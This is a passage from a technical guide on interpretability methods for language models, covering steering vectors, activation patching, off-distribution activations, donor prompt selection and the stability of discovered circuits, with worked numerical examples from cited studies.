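The edit in step 3 is the shortest one that reaches the target. Any edit that does so must satisfy β_S · Δz = η\* − η, and movement perpendicular to β_S adds length without changing the prediction. Suppose two components have coefficients 3 and 4 and the prediction has to rise by 5. The formula gives Δz = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Changing only the first component would require a move of about 1.67. Each unit is one standard deviation of a component's natural variation, so the formula's edit moves both components by less than one standard deviation.

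The choice of target can still make the edit large. On the log-odds scale, 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so an edit "to 1" has to use a target slightly below 1. The distance from 0.5 to 0.999 on this scale is about three times the distance from 0.5 to 0.9. Step 4 can also change the vector more than intended, because rebuilding it from 50 components drops everything outside them unless the researcher adds it back. An unedited control should go through the same reduction and rebuilding.

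### The verb-bias experiment

English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and how strongly they prefer one structure depends on the verb. Zhou and colleagues measured this verb bias as the probability the model gives to the "to" version, divided by the total probability of both versions, averaged over many sentence pairs. A bias near 1 means the verb favours "to".

People and language models also tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. To capture this in a vector, Zhou and colleagues gave the model several example sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded the activation at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged over ten such sequences. They made 50 steering vectors for each of 22 verbs in each of the two structures, 2,200 in total. They then added a vector to the activation at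 the verb of a new sentence with no examples before it, and measured how the model's preference changed.

The test compared four versions of each vector, with edits to the five most influential components.

| Condition | Target bias for a verb with bias b | Effect of the verb's original bias on the model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | b | positive slope |
| Flipped | 1 − b | negative slope |
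| Fully biased towards "to" | 1 | nearly flat |
| Fully biased against "to" | 0 | nearly flat |

One would expect this pattern if the edited direction carries verb bias. Flipping the value reverses the order of the verbs, and giving all verbs the same value removes the differences between them. Editing only the top component, or all 50, made no significant difference.

However, the experiment tested each verb only at its own bias, the mirror image of that bias, and the two extremes. A fitted slope doesn't distinguish a smooth response from one that jumps halfway. The method could easily test this, since multiplying Δz by a strength factor would produce any value in between, but all the reported edits use the factor that reaches the target exactly.

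The number of verbs also limits the fit. All vectors from one verb share a label, so the regression has 50 components to fit only 22 distinct values, and it could learn to recognise individual verbs. Zhou and colleagues therefore refitted the regression 22 times, leaving out one verb each time, and checked whether it ranked the missing verbs correctly. The rank correlation was weak up to layer 7 and rose to about 0.8 around layer 10. Edits already had an effect at layer 5, where the direction barely generalised to new verbs, so this early effect is weaker evidence for a general representation of verb bias than the later one.

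These vectors may also fail to reproduce what the model does when it reads real examples. With real examples in the prompt, surprising combinations of verb and structure prime more strongly, which would give a negative slope in the unchanged condition, but the steering vectors gave a positive slope. One possible reason is that each vector is an average activation added to another activation of the same kind. If the two point in similar directions, the sum is about twice as long as the activations the model normally produces at that layer. An edit can therefore shift the output predictably without reproducing the model's ordinary processing.

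### Why a box of values leaves the natural range

Giving each coefficient a range and combining the values freely is the easiest way to cover several coefficients, but it usually produces some combinations that never occur on real text, because the model's features are correlated.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that ordinary patching can also produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Take a donor at (r, 0) and a base at (0, r), measured from the centre. Patching the first coordinate from the donor into the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre, even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally. More generally, they prove that the only convex regions patching can never leave are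 boxes whose sides line up with the patched coordinates. Rotating the coordinates first, as DAS does, avoids the problem only if the activations form such a box in the rotated coordinates.

The proof guarantees only that some patches leave the disc. If the donor and base are drawn uniformly from the disc, a share of 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%, do. Sampling uniformly from the square around the disc is worse, since 21% of the points fall outside the disc. In ten dimensions, 99.75% of the points sampled from the surrounding box fall outside the ball.

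To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three methods:

- adding the difference between two average activations, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of learned features, in the same model
- patching with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch, on the price-comparison task described earlier

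Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, a form of Wasserstein distance, to measure how far three sets of altered activations were from natural ones. All three distances were larger than the baseline distance, which came from comparing the natural distribution with itself. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces exactly, at any token position. Nearly every steered activation is therefore unnatural by this strict standard. But an exact match is unlikely anyway, because prompts are finite strings of tokens, so there are only countably many of them, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. For an experiment, it matters more how far a steered activation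 is from natural ones and whether the network processes it differently.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test. For example, the change may lie in the null space of the next layer's weight matrix, so multiplying by the matrix removes it. Or the change may produce an unusual combination of values that stays on the correct side of every decision boundary. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, patching it from 3 to 1 has no effect on them, even if 1 never occurs naturally alongside the other coordinates' values.

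A departure is pernicious if it produces its result through a part of the network that is normally inactive. They give an example small enough to check by hand. A layer has three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative, and the network reports class A when the units' sum is positive:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Class A inputs give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turn on unit 1 and unit 2 respectively. Class B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on no units. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A as intended, but through the wrong mechanism, because the only active unit is unit 3, which no natural input turns on. Adding the same vector to the second B activation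 turns on unit 1, which natural A inputs also turn on, so a single steering vector can work through different mechanisms on different inputs.

The same example shows that an average of natural activations can be unnatural. The midpoint of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which turns on no unit, so the network doesn't output A.

Some pernicious changes don't show up in the tested prompts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an extra context input to the network. With natural activations, the network outputs C only when this input exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on the first B activation, the threshold is 0.75. A researcher who tested context inputs only up to 0.7 would see the expected answer every time and miss that the intervention produces C at 0.8.

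They also propose a test for harmlessness. It uses PCA to fit a flat surface to the natural activations nearest the altered one, then isolates the part of the altered activation that lies off that surface. This part is added to many other activations to check whether any output changes by more than a set tolerance. The test is useful for detecting harm, but passing it is weaker evidence of harmlessness, because a finite set of activations can miss a rare failure.

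### The subspace-patching illusion

An earlier dispute concerned the same mechanism. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) argued that patching along a learned direction can create what they called an interpretability illusion. The direction may be the sum of a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

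For example, a network with input x, hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃ copies x to its output through h₃. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the donor, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's, although h₃ still holds its base value.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Patching the whole MLP in layer 8 never flipped the model's answer. Patching one learned direction inside it removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction in the null space of the MLP's output weights. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same step, flipping 63.1% of answers instead of 74.8%.

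Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations usually vary partly in null directions, so a good direction can have a null-space part too. In their example, removing the null-space part of the direction h₃ in the copying network reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But this result depends on patching with a vector of length 0.45. Rescaling that vector to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, brings the output back to 5. With a single output, removing the null-space part and rescaling gives the same result for every direction that affects the output, so we can't use this toy network to judge whether the test is fair.

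Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything rather than a convincing false positive. A related experiment on factual recall trained a direction on a single pair of facts, where overfitting is almost certain. Both criticisms are reasons to test a learned direction on new prompts and to check whether it changes answers as well as logits. Neither rules out dormant pathways, and the layer example from Grant and colleagues shows that a simple difference of averages can activate a dormant pathway without any training.

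### Training the intervention to stay close

A researcher can discourage unnatural activations while fitting the alignment, rather than detecting them afterwards. Grant and colleagues do this with a counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should leave the network with the value u for one variable and w for another. They average the natural activations from inputs that have those values, and penalise the patched activation's distance from this average, in both length and direction. DAS minimises this penalty along with its usual error on the output.

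On the price-comparison task, a small weight on the penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a separate test with artificial activations in ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the two causal dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was slightly higher (0.9988 compared with 0.997), and the alignment transferred better to classes with different spacing.

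The method is harder to apply to continuous variables because inputs with exactly the right pair of values are rare. Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable text for each trial on the price task. The penalty also reduces harmless divergence along with the harmful kind, and they say that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. Using an average as the target is risky too, because in their three-unit example the average of the class A activations isn't classified as A.

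### Setting the ranges

The simplest realistic range for a coefficient comes from the model's own activations. The researcher runs a large set of ordinary prompts, records the projection t = u · h of each activation onto the chosen direction u, and takes two quantiles, for example the values that cut off the lowest and highest 1%. Steering by α moves the projection from t to t + α, so the permitted range of α depends on the prompt:

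q_low − t ≤ α ≤ q_high − t

Suppose the quantiles are −2 and 6. A coefficient of 4 keeps a prompt that starts at −1 within this range, but moves one that starts at 5 to 9, which is outside it. A fixed grid of coefficients therefore produces different final projections on different prompts, and it's often clearer to fix the final projection instead.

Separate limits aren't enough for several directions, because they describe a box. Take two projections with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass any limit on single coordinates that allows values between −2 and 2. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

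D² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the vector of projections, m their natural mean and Σ their covariance matrix. D is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). If the natural projections are roughly normal, about 12% of them have a larger D than (2, 2), and practically none have a D as large as that of (2, −2). A joint limit can keep only points whose D is below, say, its 99th percentile on natural prompts held out when estimating m and Σ. The permitted region is then an ellipse rather than a box, so the researcher needs a design suited to irregular shapes.

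Even a joint limit constrains only the chosen directions. The edited values may be plausible together but inconsistent with the rest of the activation, which still represents the original prompt. Grant and colleagues use several checks on the full vector, including its distance to the nearest natural activation, its distance from a flat surface through its natural neighbours, and how well a weighted average of those neighbours reproduces it. These measures are hard to interpret without comparing them to the same measures for natural activations held out from the reference set, since even two ordinary activations can be far apart in thousands of dimensions. Matched donors, which differ from the base in little besides the variable under study, reduce the inconsistency.

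Another common precaution is to compare the chosen direction with random directions of equal length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this control for a direction that switches the output of Qwen 3.5-2B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, from English to Chinese. Srivastav ran PCA on activations from 20,000 held-out sentence pairs and, from the 150 resulting components, kept the one that best separated the two languages, measured by the gap between their means relative to their spread. Srivastav scaled the steering coefficient so that a value of 1 moved an activation as far as the average difference between English and Chinese text.

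At layer 18, with a coefficient of 5, the share of Chinese characters in the output was 0.994, compared with 0.027 for random pushes of the same length, so general disruption can't explain the switch. But a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is a weak control. Its cosine with any given direction is typically around 0.02, so it may hardly affect anything the model uses. A stricter control would draw random directions from within the 150 components, where natural activations vary. The control also needs to be repeated at each layer and strength, because random pushes caused some language switching in the late layers of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

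A coefficient of 5 is five times the natural gap, which puts a typical English activation far beyond the typical Chinese one. The experiment shows that the direction can control the language, but it is weaker evidence of how the model chooses a language without intervention. Srivastav also reports the size of each push as a fraction of the activation's length, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, which makes such cases easier to spot. In the last layer, half the natural gap was enough to give a share of 0.981, but the output was prone to collapsing into repetition. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that output quality falls steadily once a push carries an activation away from its natural region. The point where quality starts to fall varies by layer and direction, so the researcher has to measure it.

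### When one straight direction is not enough

All of these ranges depend on a straight line through activation space being a sensible path, which isn't the case for some variables. For example, earlier work found that models represent the days of the week roughly in a circle. With seven equally spaced days, Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is 78% of the way from the circle to its centre. No day of the week has an activation there, and the line doesn't pass near Tuesday or Wednesday. Limits on each coordinate wouldn't rule out this midpoint, because even the centre of the circle is well within the range of every coordinate. By Mahalanobis distance, the centre would even be the most typical point.

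*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests the alternative of following a curve fitted to natural activations. The tasks are simple sums such as "What is four days after Monday?" The score adds up, along the whole path, how far the model's output probabilities are from those it produces without intervention. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which learns the curved surface without labels, writes this score as

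E = ∫₀¹ d(γ(t), M) dt

where γ(t) is the output at point t of the path, M is the set of natural outputs and d is a distance between probability distributions. Curved paths stayed close to natural outputs, and straight ones went far from them.

The evidence is more mixed for broad traits. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space of polynomial features, takes a straight step there and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. Raval and colleagues tested eight traits, such as power-seeking and rudeness, on two models with up to 4 billion parameters. The curved method had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons and the straight method in 5, with 1 tie. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but raised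 the rudeness score by only 26 points, compared with 86. These figures measure how strongly each method changes behaviour, not whether the curved paths stayed closer to natural activations, which Raval and colleagues tested only on artificial data.

They also measured distortion in activation space by compressing activations into a few coordinates. For pairs of points, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates. Many of these ratios were well above 1. However, a high ratio alone doesn't prove that the surface is curved, because a mapping that stretches everything by a factor of three would give a ratio of 3 even for a flat surface.

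In a dataset about willingness to accept correction, Raval and colleagues sorted the activations for one type of answer into clusters and computed a separate steering direction for each. These directions differed considerably from the overall one and from each other. Some of this difference could be an artefact, because averaging over a cluster at one edge of the cloud of activations tends to tilt its direction back towards the centre. Still, comparing the directions takes little effort, and if they differ, the researcher can test the claim separately in each region or restrict it to the region where one direction fits.

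### What a failure at unnatural activations refutes

An explanation may hold everywhere within the realistic limits a researcher has set but fail outside them. In the two-coefficient example, this would happen if no ordinary prompt pushed a + b above 1.5. Whether the failure counts against the explanation depends on what the researcher is claiming.

If the claim is that the network computes y = 2a, the failure refutes it, because the explanation leaves out the network's interaction between a and b. The commuting condition for faithfulness applies to every intervention that has a match, including rare or artificial ones. The failure also matters in practice, because steering the model will produce activations outside the natural range.

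The same failure doesn't refute the claim that y = 2a describes the model on ordinary text. An engineer can describe a spring's extension as a linear function of force without predicting what happens when the spring snaps. Wu and colleagues similarly say that research into how a network computes should focus on variation that real inputs produce. On this view, a success outside the natural range deserves as little weight as a failure there, since both may come from a pathway that ordinary text never activates.

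The claim about ordinary text still depends on which text counts as ordinary. Limits based on encyclopedia articles would exclude activations that appear in computer code, poetry or attempted jailbreaks. A researcher can make the scope clear by naming the prompts used to set the limits and reporting separate scores for interventions inside and outside those limits. For the triangle in the example, the score inside the limits would be perfect, and the score outside would show where y = 2a stops working.

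## Choosing prompts and donor activations for patching

Patching along one direction amounts to steering with a coefficient that the two prompts determine. The base prompt also determines the rest of the activation, which the patch doesn't change. Choosing prompt pairs therefore means choosing both the intervention values to test and the contexts in which to test them.

### Gaps that templates leave

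Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, which are sentences with slots for names, numbers or other words. Suppose a direction separates singular from plural subjects. In sentences from one template, the projection onto this direction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for singular subjects and between 5.5 and 6.5 for plural ones. Every patch between these sentences then changes the projection either by at most 1 or by 5 to 7. More pairs from the same template would not produce a change of 3, so an explanation that fails only for changes of that size would still get a perfect score.

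Plotting the steering coefficient α for every pair shows which values are missing. Other sentences, such as ones with collective nouns like "the committee", may fill these gaps. If none do, the researcher can steer to the missing values, but this may produce off-distribution activations.

Templates also cover a narrow range of contexts. Sentences built on "When Mary and John went to the store" all have nearly the same length and word order, with the names in the same places. An explanation that depends on any of these features will hold for every sentence from the template, even if it fails on other sentences.

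### Swapping and deleting the same activation

The simplest way to choose a donor is to draw it at random from the same set of prompts. This covers the values in the set, but often pairs very different prompts. Matching instead picks a donor that resembles the base in chosen respects. Zhang and Nanda recommend one-word changes, which match the donor to the base by text. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, match by the model's behaviour.

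Their main task is factual recall in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The output Y is the logit difference between the correct answer and a chosen wrong answer. They select a donor for each of 500 base prompts as follows.

1. Record Y and the total size of each layer's direct contributions to the logits.
2. Rescale these numbers so that each has the same spread across prompts.
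3. Find the ten other prompts with the most similar numbers, and take the donor from among them.

They then patched the output of one layer's attention or MLP at the last token. For the Yahoo prompt, the donor prompt was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Patching the first layer's MLP moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the model's predictions.

To measure the effect over all pairs, Guo and colleagues compute one index for swapping in the donor's activation and another for replacing the same activation with zeros:

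S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))
S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

These resemble Sobol indices, which statisticians use to divide the variance of a program's output among its inputs. The denominator includes a factor of 2 because the expected squared difference in Y between two independent prompts is 2 Var(Y). An index of 0 therefore means that the intervention doesn't change the output, and an index of 1 means that it changes the output as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would.

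The first MLP had a swap index of 0.181, the highest of the 24 components, and a zero index of about 0.078. It ranked ninth by zero ablation, and eleventh and thirteenth by two other common importance scores. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive difference, S_swap − S_zero, as a sign that the component carries content specific to the prompt, because wrong content then does more damage than no content. A negative difference suggests that later layers mainly depend on the component's output being present.

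Part of this difference is arithmetic, however. Suppose a component adds an amount to Y that has mean m and variance C across prompts. An independent donor changes Y by 2C in expected squared terms, and zeros change it by C + m². The difference between the indices is then

S_swap − S_zero = (C − m²) / (2 Var(Y))

The difference between swapping and zeroing is positive whenever the component's contribution varies a lot relative to its average. Guo and colleagues derive the same relationship under more general assumptions. When they used the average activation instead of zeros, the difference stayed positive for the components of interest. This check adds little support because, in this simple model, a swap always produces twice the expected squared change that the average activation does, so the difference would be positive for any component whose contribution varies.

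### A warning sign and its limits

If components varied independently, changing one could not affect the output more than changing all of them, so the swap index could not exceed 1. Guo and colleagues therefore treat an index above 1 as a warning of off-distribution activations and don't interpret those components. In GPT-2 small, the index exceeded 1 in 3 of 72 cases (24 components on three tasks), all in the first layer. In one example from a copying task, patching the first MLP lowered the correct token's rank from first to 3,408th.

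An index below 1 provides little reassurance. When Guo and colleagues replaced the donor activation with Gaussian noise, which no prompt produces, the index was 0.101 for the first MLP and 0.033 for the attention in layer 9 (counting from zero). Neither value triggers the warning. With matched donors, the same components scored 0.181 and 0.044, so more than half of each effect may come from general disruption rather than the donor's content. This noise control takes no more compute than the swap itself.

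### What matching leaves out

Matching donors on the output and on layer contributions ignores syntax, entity type and the kind of fact. The matching also made little difference in experiments by Guo and colleagues, who varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 100 and then used random donors. The first MLP's index ranged from 0.124 to 0.189 with no clear trend, and was 0.167 with random donors. Donors from a different task had a larger effect on the attention in layer 9, raising its index from 0.044 to 0.083.

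The matched donors had a somewhat different mix of relations (such as "is owned by" or "is a citizen of") from the base prompts. Cramér's V, which is 0 when the mixes are identical, was 0.229, but it was already 0.173 with random pairing. Reweighting the pairs to correct the imbalance raised the first MLP's index only from 0.181 to 0.197.

The average hid far larger differences between relations. The first MLP's index was 0.93 for ownership, 0.57 for occupation and 0.35 for genre, yet half of the 22 relations scored 0.10 or less. The Yahoo example belongs to the most sensitive relation, so it isn't typical of the dataset. Better matching or reweighting would not have revealed the differences between relations, because both still produce a single average.

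### Crossing the factors

A factorial design varies several factors in combination so researchers can separate their effects. Guo and colleagues use one to find out which part of a fact a component carries. They took 47 subjects that each appear with at least three relations and built 141 pairs of each type in the table.

| Donor prompt | Swap index, first MLP | Swap index, attention in layer 9 |
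|---|---|---|
| different subject, different relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| different subject, same relation | 0.081 | almost unchanged |
| same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |

Patching the first MLP loses most of its effect when the donor prompt has the same relation as the original, while patching the attention in layer 9 loses most of its effect when the donor has the same subject. The first MLP therefore seems to carry mainly the relation, and the later attention mainly the subject. Random donors usually change both the subject and the relation, so they would not let us tell which one a component carries.

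A simpler explanation for the first MLP is that it may carry the prompt's wording and not the relation. It comes after only one attention layer, so its output at the last token depends heavily on the last word, which is part of how the prompt phrases the relation ("owned by", "found in"). Varying the last word independently of the relation would separate the two explanations. Some prompt pairs would express the same relation with different last words, and others would express different relations with the same last word.

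The matching was also looser for same-subject pairs, whose values of Y differed 1.63 times as much as those of same-relation pairs. Looser matching would tend to raise the index, so it can't explain the low value of 0.014 for attention. It could have contributed to the 0.172 for the first MLP, although the experiments with different numbers of neighbours suggest its effect is small.

### How circuits change with the sample of prompts

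Many researchers use patching to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. They score each connection on every prompt, average its scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts.

With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Scores from faster methods that estimate a patch's effect from gradients varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. Méloux and colleagues then used gradient-based methods to find circuits in three models on three tasks. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

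| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Shared connections, if both circuits are the same size |
|---|---|---|
| resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 72% |
| generating a new dataset | 0.790 | 88% |
| paraphrasing | 0.799 | 89% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. Variation between prompts can't explain all of the instability. If a score's standard deviation is half its mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. Connections with scores far above the cutoff should then survive resampling, while those near it will pass in some samples and not in others. Counting every connection equally makes these changes near the cutoff look as important as the loss of a central connection.

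Some of the circuits also matched the full model poorly. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't surprising that they change easily. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. That is a reasonable minimum to report, but it measures whether the method gives consistent results, not whether they are correct.

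### How circuits change with the template

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separated the effect of resampling prompts from the effect of changing their wording. For each template, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with their scoring method, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step, overlapped at least as much as those found with a leading gradient-based method. Better estimation can therefore reduce some of the instability.

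Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on two other tasks and in a second model. A circuit found by averaging over a mixture of templates may therefore not describe how the model processes any one of them.

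*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports similar clusters for the indirect-object task using a different method. The same attention heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. A donor from another template may therefore supply the right information in a form that the base prompt's later layers don't use. If a patch between templates fails, that is evidence against a shared representation, but not against the explanation within each template.

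Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their evidence shows that a claim tested on a few templates shouldn't be assumed to hold for all wordings, but it doesn't establish that every new template brings a new mechanism, because two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing.

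### Different circuits that work alike

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in function. They used a copying task in which a sequence of random words partly repeats and the model predicts the next word of the repeated part. They kept the template fixed and varied only the words, which they chose by frequency in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed-frequency control, with three samples of each, on five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

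Circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model. For circuits from different bands, the average was slightly lower, by 0.013 to 0.032. This gap was statistically reliable in every model, so someone comparing only the circuits' structure might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

The functional tests mostly contradicted this:

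- Circuits from one sample worked equally well on another sample from the same band, with accuracy between 0.990 and 1.017 times the original.
- In all models except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five and the full circuit.
- Adding a band's own connections to the common core helped other bands almost as much as that band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same band and 0.733 on the others.

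Only about 1% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three samples, so most were probably interchangeable routes that the search happened to keep. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue. The same procedure detected differences in structure and function in these models, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

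Patching the residual stream at the last token between bands also gave an IIA of at least 0.94 in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism because, in late layers, the stream at that position already contains the answer, so replacing all of it transfers the answer however the model computed it.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. A researcher who sampled only common words would have found a circuit that works much worse on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller size of the circuits from common words. The pattern mostly reversed on a second task.

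The study by Wu and colleagues changed the wording, while this one changed only the words in the slots, so the two don't conflict. Testing circuits from each template on every other template would show whether the near-zero overlap between template groups reflects different computations. Any explanation can be tested the same way, by fitting it under each condition and scoring it under all of them.

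### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

For these tests, the researcher must choose the conditions in advance. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the patching results to find groups of inputs on which an explanation works.

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its mistakes don't count against the explanation.
2. Find an alignment, for example by DAS.
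3. Patch between every two inputs in both directions. Connect them in a graph if the network gives the predicted output both times, for every variable.
4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections are present. Remove it and repeat.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

A group in which every pair is connected is called a clique, and finding the largest one in a graph is generally intractable. Li and colleagues therefore start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly add the input that keeps the group densest. The number of patches limits the method more than the search does, because n inputs require n(n − 1) patches for each variable, or 39,800 for 200 inputs.

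In the main example, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each of the three statements is true in half of the inputs. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, but with an IIA of only about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two groups, each with a high IIA. "A and B" was false in one group, so the answer was C, and true in the other, so the answer was always "true".

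A score near 0.78 is about what we would expect if the place holds only C. After a patch, the network combines "A and B" from the base with C from the donor, while the explanation predicts the donor's whole answer. The two disagree only if the donor's C is false, which has probability 1/2, and the two inputs differ on "A and B", which has probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The expected IIA is therefore 1 − 3/16, or 0.81. The low score comes almost entirely from pairs that cross between the groups, and the remedy is to split the answer into two variables, "A and B" and C. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" separated out A.

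A high score within a group can be trivial, however. When "A and B" is true for both inputs, the explanation predicts "true" every time, and a patch that did nothing would pass. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' test for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so these scores don't show that the subspace represents language. A group's score can support the explanation only if the group contains different values of the variable.

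Another of their tests meets this condition. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the explanation worked well for the first three positions and the last one. A simple rule that selected these four positions gave an IIA of 90% on new inputs. A classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%. A classifier can also raise IIA by accepting fewer inputs, so the share of inputs it accepts should be reported with its IIA.

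A researcher can legitimately restrict an explanation to the inputs where it works if they state the restriction as part of the claim. But the search deliberately picks inputs with good results, so their scores are biased upwards. To get an unbiased score, the researcher must use new inputs and have the classifier assign each one to a group before running any patches on it.

### From prompt factors to scores by stratum

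The same concerns apply to a study that starts with no groups at all. A workable procedure is as follows.

The prompt factors to list include the variable under test, the template, the frequency and length of the words that fill it, the order of the items, and the language. For pairs of base and donor prompts, the list also includes the factors the two share.

**It is better to cross the factors, or at least stratify by them, than to sample prompts at random.** Stratifying means dividing the prompts into groups by factor and sampling from each group. Random sampling can miss most groups. If a researcher creates addition problems by drawing two numbers uniformly from 0 to 99,999,999, 81% of the problems will have two eight-digit numbers, and practically none will have two one-digit numbers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, instead crossed the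 lengths of the two numbers, studying Gemma-2-2B on all 64 combinations of one to eight digits. The combinations formed about five families with similar importance scores for the model's connections, though the number of families depends on how similar the scores must be. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from those with it second, and accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points.

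Four templates, two name orders and three frequency bands give 24 groups of prompts, and therefore 576 combinations of base and donor groups. A smaller design classifies pairs by whether the donor matches the base on each of template, name order and frequency band, which gives eight types. Testing 50 pairs of each type takes 400 trials and shows which differences break the patch. Within each type, the base prompts should cover all 24 groups as evenly as possible.

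Computing the intervention value α for every pair can reveal gaps in the values covered for each template. Additional donors can fill these gaps. The report should list any values reached only by steering as a separate group.

The researcher should fit the alignment and any classifier on some templates and compute the score on others. If prompts are split at random, sentences from the same template end up in both the fitting set and the test set, and the score is weak evidence about new wordings. With whole templates held out, the number of held-out templates matters more than the number of prompts. If an explanation passes on ten randomly sampled templates, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all templates that break it is still 26%. Templates that one person writes in an afternoon are probably more alike than a random sample.

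**Results should include a score for each stratum**, along with the number of pairs and the raw error. Normalised scores can be misleading for single prompts. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, so dividing by it magnified small errors. The recovery score has the same weakness. If the donor and base runs differ by only 0.1 in logit difference, an error of 0.5 in logit difference becomes an error of 5 in the score.

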